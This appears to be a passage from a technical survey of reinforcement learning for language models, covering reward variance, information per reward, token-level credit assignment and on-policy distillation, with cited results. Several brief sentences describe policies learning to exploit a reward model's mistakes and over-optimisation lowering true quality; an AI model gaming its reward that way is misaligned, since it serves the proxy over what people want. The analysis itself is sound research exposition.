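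| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The 32-point gap on Llama dialogue probably overstates the case against PPO. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run that better tuning might have fixed. A more telling result is how well plain REINFORCE did without a critic or extra samples per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise is less of a problem than in reinforcement learning from scratch.

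Li and colleagues found the opposite problem when they trained on mathematics with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Runs with the usual group baselines improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and performance collapsed. The two results are compatible if noise grows with length, since a 60-token reply contains far fewer decisions than a long chain of reasoning.

Their remedy is a baseline that changes from token to token. At token t it is a weighted average of the group's scores:

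baseline(t) = sum of (score × W(t)) / sum of W(t)

W(t) adds up the measure described above, 1 − 2p + the sum of squared probabilities, over a response's tokens so far. Responses with many uncertain choices add most to the noise, so they count most in the baseline. The calculation uses probabilities the model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation. With 4 responses per problem, the method matched its own results with 32, and used 66% fewer tokens in ordinary reasoning and 68% fewer when the model could run code. Token use fell only about threefold although groups were eight times smaller, so the small-group runs must have needed more steps or longer responses. These experiments used answers that a rule could check, and nobody has shown the same saving with a reward model.

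Larger batches can be combined with any of these methods. The standard error of an update is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many. Developers can generate those responses in parallel, and less noisy updates allow larger steps, so a larger batch can reduce the number of updates and the wall-clock time, even though it uses more generated responses. It doesn't show which part of a response led to the score. The next section explains token-level rewards and distillation, which address that problem directly.

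### One bit per response

Some researchers think the small amount of information in each score is a more basic limit than noise. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, argues that policy gradient training gets about one bit of information per episode (one generated response and its score), while supervised learning gets an amount proportional to the number of tokens.

Each update is the advantage multiplied by a sum of token gradients. Anyone with a copy of the policy could compute those gradients without knowing what the developers want, so all the information about the goal comes from the advantage. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log2(B) bits, so a pass-or-fail score carries at most one. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, the run provided at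 most 320,000 bits, or 40,000 bytes. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, got 5.3 million bits from its training.

If training provides so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the smallest version, with 3 million trained parameters, learned as well as a model with all 8 billion parameters trained.

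The gap looks even wider per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information late in pretraining, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning chains and less than 1 bit per million tokens on the longest agent tasks.

A pass-or-fail score provides the most information, an average of one bit, when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, and at one in 10,000 it falls to 0.0015 bits. Showing the model a correct answer that it would have given once in 10,000 tries provides about 13 bits.

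The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects objections to this accounting. Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution ought to change the weights far more than confirming a common one. Such a success does carry 20 bits, but it happens only once in a million tries, so the average stays far below one bit. Susan Zhang makes a stronger objection, that the limit comes from using a single pass-or-fail score for the whole response and that intermediate rewards would lift it. Thinking Machines similarly concedes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients and that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information.

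### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and gains sometimes appear within the first ten, whereas pretraining achieves very little in ten updates. Bits per token therefore don't determine the speed of learning. If they did, reinforcement learning on language models would be extremely slow.

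The likely explanation is that all the bits in a success-or-failure score concern the task, while most of those a model learns from predicting a page of text concern that page's wording. A pretrained model also has most of the skills it needs, so the training only has to select among behaviours the model can already produce. Reinforcement learning systems that started from scratch, such as the early ones for Atari games, had to learn everything from the reward and needed enormous amounts of play.

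In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems while updating only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 parameters, reached 83%. They argue that repeated sampling separates signal from noise, because features that affect the reward consistently correlate with it while everything else cancels out. A worked solution doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to store them all.

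The useful part of what the model learned therefore fitted into 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, with 4 responses each, over three passes, so up to 90,000 bits of reward were available. The number of available bits was hardly the limiting factor in this case, and most of the responses went towards averaging out noise. However, the same untrained model scored 88% in another test setup, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Finally, the experiment compares how much each method must store rather than how many examples it needs.

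Fine-tuning a model on its own best responses tends to do worse than a policy gradient, even though it provides a training target for every token. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this with RAFT, which keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. RLOO, a policy-gradient method, matched or beat RAFT while using two responses per prompt instead of four. The policy wrote these responses itself, so it learns nothing new from their tokens, and picking the best of four conveys at most two bits. The comparison shows that RAFT wastes information by discarding the other three responses, but it is weak evidence about learning from text that someone else wrote.

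The bit count limits how much new information training can supply, but it doesn't reliably indicate how quickly a model can improve at a task it can almost do. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of both claims for a simplified language model. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability a, the number of scored responses needed to make it reliable grows roughly with 1/a. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. These results are compatible with the guess in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article that, in the long run, reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the areas developers train on but much less of the breadth that came from pretraining.

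### When the score comes from a reward model

Both sides of this debate had in mind tasks like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Preference training differs from these tasks in ways that support each side on some points.

The information gap between supervised learning and a policy gradient is smaller for chat responses than for long reasoning chains, because chat responses are often short and a reward model gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. A 60-token reply might offer 60 bits to supervised learning and 4 bits to a policy gradient, if the policy can use 16 distinct score levels. That is a factor of 15, compared with thousands for long reasoning chains. Storing the score more precisely adds little, because a reward model's 32-bit score contains fewer than 32 bits of information about the response's quality.

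The claim that every bit bears on the goal is much weaker here, because the bits describe the reward model, which only approximates what people want. In Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful-writing run, the labels contained at most 1,250 bytes about people's preferences, while the 2 million generated responses could provide 250,000 bytes about the reward model, even at one bit each. The policy can therefore learn far more about the reward model than the reward model learned from people, and some of that extra information will reflect the reward model's mistakes.

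Averaging over more responses reduces only random errors. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, RLOO still performed fairly well. But if a reward model consistently overrates long answers, a larger batch or a better baseline only helps the policy learn to write long answers sooner. *DeepSeekMath* also expects an old reward model to become less adequate as the policy changes, and reports experiments with retraining it on the policy's newer responses, mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

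## Giving credit to individual tokens

If developers knew how much each token had added to a response's score, they wouldn't need hundreds of responses to learn that a recipe scored badly because of its oven temperature. Some methods try to get this information from the labels and reward model that developers already have, for example by spreading the final score over the text. Others get it from an outside source, usually another model that grades every token. Grading by another model has produced the largest reported savings, but it only works if a model with the desired behaviour already exists.

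### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Extra rewards can change what the policy learns. If developers gave 0.1 for every token to encourage detail, 100 tokens of padding would earn 10 points, and the policy would learn to pad. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that one form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, avoids this problem. Developers choose a number Phi, the potential, for every partial response, and at each token they add

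extra reward = Phi(text after the token) − Phi(text before the token)

with Phi set to 0 once the response has ended. Over a whole response the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards add up to −Phi(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't change, even with a KL penalty.

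Suppose a user asks whether mixing bleach and ammonia is safe. The policy answers "No, never", which the reward model scores at 4. Let Phi be 1 for the prompt alone and 3 for the prompt followed by "No".

| Token | Original reward | Phi before | Phi after | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| , | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| never | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | | | 3 |

If the reward model scores "Yes, always" at −3, that answer's shaped total is −4, whatever potentials its partial versions have. Shaping leaves the 7-point gap between the two answers unchanged, but it moves most of the credit for the good answer to "No", the token that decided it.

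How much this helps depends on PPO's lambda. With lambda at 1, PPO adds up all the rewards from a token onward, and that sum is the final score minus Phi(text before the token). Phi is then a token-level baseline, which reduces noise but adds no information about the goal, and a perfect critic would make it redundant. With a lower lambda and an imperfect critic, Phi also affects which tokens get credit, so a bad choice can slow training or misdirect it, even though the theorem guarantees that the optimum stays the same.

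### Dividing up the reward model's score

The reward model can supply the potential. *RED* (2024) describes a method that scores the response after every token and gives each token the change in score as its reward. In the example, if the reward model scored the prompt alone at 1 and the partial answers at 3, the three tokens would get the shaped rewards in the table. But reward models learn from finished responses, so their scores for unfinished ones may not mean much.

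*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens of a response. These weights measure how heavily the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method averages them over the last layer, rescales them to sum to one, and gives each token that share of the score. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway. But every share has the same sign as the score, so a bad token in a response with a positive score still gets a positive reward.

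Chan and colleagues' method is only partly potential-based shaping, although they present it as such. A potential may depend only on the text so far, but each token's share depends on the final score, which later tokens help determine. The shares add up to the right total for each response, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward. If four tokens each get a quarter of the score, the last one gets credit for only a quarter of its effect on the score. The KL penalty doesn't shrink in the same way, so training can settle on a slightly different policy.

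*SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy and instead uses Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. A segment's Shapley value is the change in score from adding that segment, averaged over every order in which the segments can be added. This measures each segment's contribution directly, but calculating it exactly for ten segments requires scoring 1,024 combinations.

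Identifying which tokens deserve credit may matter less than the design of these methods suggests. Chan and colleagues included a control that spread the score evenly over all tokens. In dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the average reward during training was 5.78 for ordinary RLHF, 6.44 for the even spread and 6.55 for attention weights. The even spread therefore achieved about 86% of the gain from attention weights without any information about which tokens mattered. Attention weights clearly beat both alternatives only on the smallest task, in which GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews. On that task, ordinary RLHF also became unstable as reviews grew longer, while the even spread stayed stable, though the researchers hadn't searched extensively for better settings.

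### Token rewards from a DPO model

A model trained with DPO contains more detailed information about the labels than a reward model's single score. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, extract it with a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO):

1. Train a model with DPO on the labelled pairs.
2. Have the policy write a response, and give each token the reward beta1 × log(DPO model's probability / reference probability).
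3. Subtract the usual KL penalty, beta2 × log(policy's probability / reference probability), and add the score of a small reward model at the last token.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and repeat from step 2.

If the DPO model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the token's reward is beta1 × log 4, or about 1.39 × beta1. If both models give a token the same probability, its reward is zero.

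These numbers are meaningful because of a property of the optimal policy. Write V*(text) for the best expected score obtainable from that text onward, after the KL penalty. Then for every token

beta × log(optimal probability / reference probability) = reward at that token + V*(text after) − V*(text before)

This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. A perfect DPO model would therefore show how much each token improved or damaged the response's prospects. A real DPO model is trained on a limited number of noisy labels, so it only approximates this.

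Zhong and colleagues tested whether RTO's benefit comes from the DPO model's judgment of whole responses or from how it spreads credit across tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, RTO's length-corrected win rate was 27.0%. It fell to 23.8% when they moved each sentence's rewards to the end of the sentence, and to 21.1% when they moved all the rewards to the end of the response. They also tried subtracting the total of the DPO rewards at the last token, so that only the ordinary reward model determined a response's total reward. The win rate was then 27.5%, so the gain came from how the DPO rewards were spread across tokens.

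They also prove that token rewards can save an exponential number of samples. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, finding the best response takes A^H scored responses if each gets a single score. With token rewards it takes at most A^(k+1), provided that the expert model supplying the rewards gives some response a probability of at least A^(−k). If A = 2, H = 20 and k = 1, the learner needs about a million responses with single scores and at most 4 with token rewards. But the proof uses an expert's token probabilities as the rewards, and these already contain most of the information the learner needs. It also assumes that a learner with whole-response scores can't generalise from one response to a similar one.

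### Larger units than a token

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats several tokens as one action instead of giving credit to each token separately. The policy still writes one token at a time. The algorithm then splits the response into groups of, for example, five tokens and multiplies the token probabilities within each group. Each group gets one critic estimate, one advantage and one clipping decision.

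Grouping tokens into larger actions probably helps because it makes PPO rely less on the critic. It adds no information, and it doesn't change the plain policy gradient, which already sums the tokens' log-probabilities. But PPO multiplies the final score's direct effect by lambda for each action it steps back from the end. With lambda at 0.95, only 14% of that effect reaches the first of 40 tokens, and the critic's estimates must supply the rest. Grouping the tokens in fives leaves eight actions, and 70% of the effect reaches the first.

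The results for different group sizes fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, the reward model's scores were highest when the whole response was a single action, which gives the critic the fewest values to estimate. However, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from groups of five, and groups of ten scored best on dialogue. In tests with 50 examples each, people preferred the 2-billion-parameter model trained with grouping to the one trained with ordinary PPO 74% of the time on summaries but only 52% on dialogue.

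Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that the sentence is the natural unit, because people judge claims, instructions and tone rather than isolated tokens. Their method works in four steps:

1. Replace each sentence with several alternatives, and record how the reward model's score for the whole response changes.
2. Estimate each sentence's influence from these changes, and divide the score among the sentences with a bargaining formula that stops one sentence from crowding out the others.
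3. Use a small network to divide each sentence's share among its tokens.
4. Scale the PPO advantages by the result, within fixed limits.

The first step takes a lot of compute because the reward model has to score every altered response, but it made training more stable. At a higher learning rate, a version that adjusted credit only between tokens was more prone to early instability than one that worked only with sentences.

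It is less clear which stage improves the final answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to the token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%, which suggests that the token stage contributed more. With a reward model as the judge, the order reversed. Zhong and colleagues found that finer rewards worked better throughout, but their token rewards come from a model that learned from many labels, whereas the token weights in *S2T-RLHF* divide up a single score.

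| Method | Model and task | Result against PPO with one final score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, Chan and colleagues | GPT-2, positive film reviews | Reached PPO's best reward in under half the steps |
| Groups of tokens, Chai and colleagues | Gemma 2B, Reddit summaries | Matched PPO's reward after 1,700 updates instead of 3,700 |
| DPO token rewards, Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Matched PPO with about an eighth of the data, and finished at 27.0% against 19.5% |
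| Sentences, then tokens, Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B, helpful and harmless dialogue | Won 53% of comparisons and lost 36.5%; no figure for speed |

The first two speed-ups are measured by the reward model's score, which can rise while quality falls. The result for RTO is stronger because a separate judge compared the answers and the PPO baseline had a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters against RTO's 1 billion. However, RTO needs an extra DPO run before PPO can start.

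Token-level signals can also fail when developers train a model with LoRA, as *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) explains. LoRA keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the two models' token probabilities differ very little. Methods that divide credit according to those differences can give every token nearly the same share, or give almost all the credit to a few arbitrary tokens. *ARCA* instead weights each token by how much LoRA's added matrices change the model's internal state at that point. In a small test on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, this avoided both extremes, but accuracy was only competitive with the baselines.

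### A critic that reads other attempts

The critics in the previous section were too inaccurate to assign credit to single tokens. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, think the task is too hard as usually posed. From half a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic has to work out what the right answer is and also how the policy is likely to continue. They make this easier by showing the critic other attempts at the same problem:

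1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. To evaluate one solution, the critic, itself a language model, gets the problem and the other solutions with their marks.
3. At every token of the solution, it estimates the probability that the final answer will be right.
4. Training compares these estimates with the actual result.
5. The finished critic then provides token-level advantages for PPO. With lambda at 0, a token's advantage is simply the change in the estimated probability of success.

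The critic must not be given the mark of the solution it is evaluating, or any other information about how that solution continues. Otherwise it could output the mark as its estimate at every token, so the estimate would never change and every advantage would be zero. When Manvi and colleagues gave a critic this information, its training error fell to zero and its estimates were uncorrelated with those of the proper critic.

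Giving the critic other attempts reduced its squared error from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third of a solution, where prediction is hardest. Adding more attempts had diminishing returns, with each doubling lowering the critic's loss by about 10%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 responses and tested it on competition problems (AIME 2025) and a broader set (MATH-500).

| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
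|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, lambda 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, lambda 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, in-context critic, lambda 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, in-context critic, lambda 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

Lowering lambda ruined training with the ordinary critic, much as Ahmadian and colleagues found in RLHF, but produced by far the best result with the in-context critic. The problem therefore seems to have been the ordinary critic's inaccuracy.

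The figure of 1,024 responses does not include all the data available to the critic, however. Each of those responses came from a group of 32, so the critic could draw on about 32,000 marked solutions to these problems alone, and it had trained on many more. The method needs fewer new responses because it makes better use of old ones. Manvi and colleagues tested only one small model, on mathematics with right-or-wrong marks, and kept the critic fixed. With a preference reward model, the same approach would need no extra human labels, since the reward model could score all the attempts, but nobody has shown that it works in that setting.

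### A teacher that grades every token

The methods so far try to make better use of a given set of labels or marks. Distillation brings in knowledge from another model. In its ordinary form, a teacher model writes responses and a student model learns to imitate them. The student learns only from situations that the teacher gets into, so it gets no practice in recovering from early mistakes that the teacher would never make.

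On-policy distillation has the student do the writing:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the response in one pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. Each token gets the advantage log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. A policy-gradient update applies these advantages to the student.

If the student gave a token a 60% probability and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −4.1. If those probabilities are 50% and 90%, the advantage is 0.6. On average, these updates reduce KL(student, teacher), which researchers call the reverse KL because ordinary imitation reduces KL(teacher, student).

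*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treats it as arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding tokens.

RTO is closely related to this. If its two coefficients are equal, each token's reward becomes beta × log(DPO model's probability / policy's probability), which is the same signal with the DPO model as the teacher. However, RTO's teacher is trained on the available labels, whereas a separate teacher can provide information that those labels don't contain.

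Thinking Machines Lab made two comparisons, both on mathematics with Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters. In one, a student that had already learned from 400,000 prompts with worked solutions scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolation, ordinary distillation would have needed roughly 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times the compute to reach the same score. The range depends mainly on whether one counts the compute used to generate the teacher's solutions. In the Qwen team's own figures, which involve no extrapolation, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

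In the other comparison, the researchers trained the base model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. They estimated that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches. But producing the teacher required the original 70 steps, so getting from the base model to the final student took more training than reinforcement learning alone.

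On-policy distillation therefore needs a teacher that already has the wanted behaviour, which in preference training means a model whose answers people already like. This is realistic for a company that wants a small version of its large model, or whose model has lost some of its good behaviour after training on something else. Thinking Machines Lab tested the second case. After training on a mixture of company documents and chat data, Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 79% on a test of instruction following. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the student kept what it had learned from the documents. A developer who wants a behaviour that no existing model shows still has to get it from labels and rewards.

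### When distillation fails

A teacher with higher test scores isn't necessarily a better one. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The first teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second, a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own family, scored slightly higher than the first but produced no improvement in the student.

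They then reversed the process, using the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. Distilling from its earlier version erased everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter model had almost the same effect, even though that model outscored the student. Distillation moves a student towards the teacher's token probabilities in the situations the student encounters, where the large and small models from the same training process behaved almost identically.

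Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student hasn't, and must reason similarly enough to the student. They measure similarity by the overlap between the tokens that each model considers most likely. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but stagnated in failed runs. When the two models were very different, first training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses helped. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helped, though it made the student's outputs less varied.

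The reason the 7-billion-parameter teacher failed remains uncertain. Its average grades separated right from wrong solutions about as well as the successful teacher's did, so they contained useful information. Li and colleagues suggest that its grades for different tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

Grades also become less reliable as responses grow longer. When the teacher took over a solution after the student's first 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. Training worked best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and it became unstable late in the run when the limit was 10,000 or 15,000. Most chat answers are far shorter, so length should be less of a problem in preference training than in training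 on long reasoning.

### Which model should get the sparse reward

If a small model can learn efficiently from a good teacher, it may be better to use scarce labels to train the teacher. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, using a fixed set of mathematics problems to improve Qwen3-1.7B. They compared training the small model directly with GRPO to training an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO and then transferring what it had learned to the small model. The transfer started with imitation of the teacher's solutions, followed by on-policy distillation.

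| How the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the small model | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Transfer from the 8B teacher before its GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Transfer from the 8B teacher after its GRPO training | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, without the initial imitation | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with imitation only | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards suit a strong model, which can find good solutions by itself, and dense grading suits a small model that has to copy them. A larger teacher wasn't enough by itself, because students taught by the 8-billion-parameter model before its own reinforcement learning did worse than students trained directly. The results followed the same order for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 55.4% when taught by the teacher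 before its reinforcement learning, 59.8% with direct GRPO, and 62.1% when taught by the teacher after its reinforcement learning.

Sparse rewards became useful to the small model again after it learned from the teacher. In a separate experiment, the researchers used half of the problems for the transfer and then ran GRPO on the small model with the other half, which raised its MATH-500 score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Repeating the earlier problems raised it only to 75.7%.

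These comparisons hold the number of labelled problems fixed, but not the compute, and reinforcement learning takes much more compute on an 8-billion-parameter teacher than on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The extra compute is easier to justify if one teacher serves several students. The problems also had checkable answers. With a preference reward model, a strong teacher might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and distillation would then train the student, token by token, to do the same.

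## Reward models that barely separate likely responses

Methods for assigning credit to tokens can only divide up differences between scores. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the policy gradient is close to zero, even when a much better response exists. More samples don't solve this, because they only make the estimate of that small gradient more accurate.

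### The exact gradient

A language model turns numbers called logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy has one adjustable logit z(y) for each whole response instead of computing logits token by token:

pi(y) = exp(z(y)) / sum of exp(z) over all responses

The effect of one logit on the expected reward follows in three steps:

1. Raising z(y) by a small amount h raises the probability of y by h × pi(y) × (1 − pi(y)).
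2. It lowers the probability of every other response y' by h × pi(y) × pi(y').
3. Multiplying each change by the response's reward, adding up and dividing by h gives

gradient for z(y) = pi(y) × (r(y) − mean reward)

With a KL penalty, the reward minus the penalty takes the place of r. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the formula holds as written. For the earlier example with three responses, where the mean reward is 0.1002, it gives:

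| Response | Probability | Reward minus mean | Gradient for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.1002 | −0.0902 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.8998 | 0.0899 |
| C | 0.0001 | 2.8998 | 0.00029 |

C is the best response by far, but its logit starts rising about 310 times more slowly than B's. With exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty, B reaches 90% probability after about 13 units of training time (update steps multiplied by the learning rate), while C overtakes B only after about 370,000 units. In between, B's rise lowers the probability of C as well as A, and C falls below two in a million before it recovers. A real language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so learning to write B might also make C more or less likely. But the example shows that progress can be slow even without bad luck in sampling.

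### When likely responses score alike

Reward variance is the average of (r − mean reward)² over the policy's responses to a prompt. It measures the spread of the reward model's scores, not the noise in gradient estimates. The sizes of the gradients in the table add up to the average distance between a response's reward and the mean, which is at most the standard deviation (the square root of the reward variance). So if the variance is near zero, every logit's gradient is too.

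Suppose a second reward model scores A at 0, B at 0.01 and C at 3. It ranks the three responses in the same order as the first model, so a test that checks only the ranking would give both models the same result. But the gradients add up to only 0.0023, about 77 times less than the first model's 0.18. C's high score adds little to the total because the gradient for C is its score minus the mean, multiplied by its probability of one in ten thousand.

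Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for models that choose one token at a time. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for each prompt

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × (reward variance)^(1/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and J is the most that a change in the parameters can move the next-token logits. The cube root comes from splitting the responses into two groups:

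1. Choose a distance c. Responses whose reward is within c of the mean contribute at most 2 × L × J × c, because only differences from the mean matter.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other responses have a total probability of at most variance / c². They contribute at most 4 × L × J × variance / c².
3. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes the two limits add up to the bound above.

The mean reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient vanishes whether the likely responses are all excellent or all terrible. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, and prompts whose likely responses have nearly equal scores still contribute little compared with the others.

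Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so all its responses received about equally low rewards. Across prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of the rewards and the later change in mean reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

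Poor exploration could also explain that pattern, so the researchers built classification tasks with few enough answers to compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs with low reward variance, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

### Why the gradient stays small

A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it soon grew. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that it can't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

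time ≥ constant × (initial reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is an average over the training prompts. The constant depends on beta, L, J and the size of the gain. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to gains in both the true reward and the reward model's score.

The reason is a feedback loop:

1. The parameters move at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, which is at most proportional to variance^(1/3).
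2. When the parameters move, the variance changes at a rate at most proportional to the variance itself, because each response's contribution changes only as its probability does.
3. Together these limit the growth rate of the variance to a constant times variance^(4/3).
4. Solving this gives variance at time t ≤ initial variance / (1 − k × initial variance^(1/3) × t)³, where k is 8 × L² × J². The variance can't grow much until t is a sizeable fraction of 1 / (k × initial variance^(1/3)).

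The gradient would grow again if the policy began to write responses with clearly different scores, but the policy can only learn to do so by following the gradient, which is still small.

The theorem gives a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. It also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. J might grow during training and partly offset the low variance, though the paper's experiments suggest this effect is too small to matter.

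For policies with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, if all its scores lie in a narrow range. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but scores one good response far above the rest. The time needed is then at most inversely proportional to that response's initial probability.

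### Accuracy against speed

To test this on a real language model, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used them to label all the pairs. They trained five reward models, which differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose pair came from the initial policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models wrote. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so the variances are comparable.

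| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with reward models that were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's responses. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models even gave better results than the unsqueezed true reward.

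After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in true reward, at 0.94.

The negative correlations don't establish that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so comparing those models can't separate the two effects. The squeezed model is the strongest evidence that variance matters, because it differs from the true reward only in how far apart its scores are.

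The advantage of the inaccurate reward models was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their mistakes (a later section covers this over-optimisation). Policies trained with accurate reward models tended to drift less from the reference model in reaching a given true reward. High variance therefore helps most when training is short, as it often is in RLHF.

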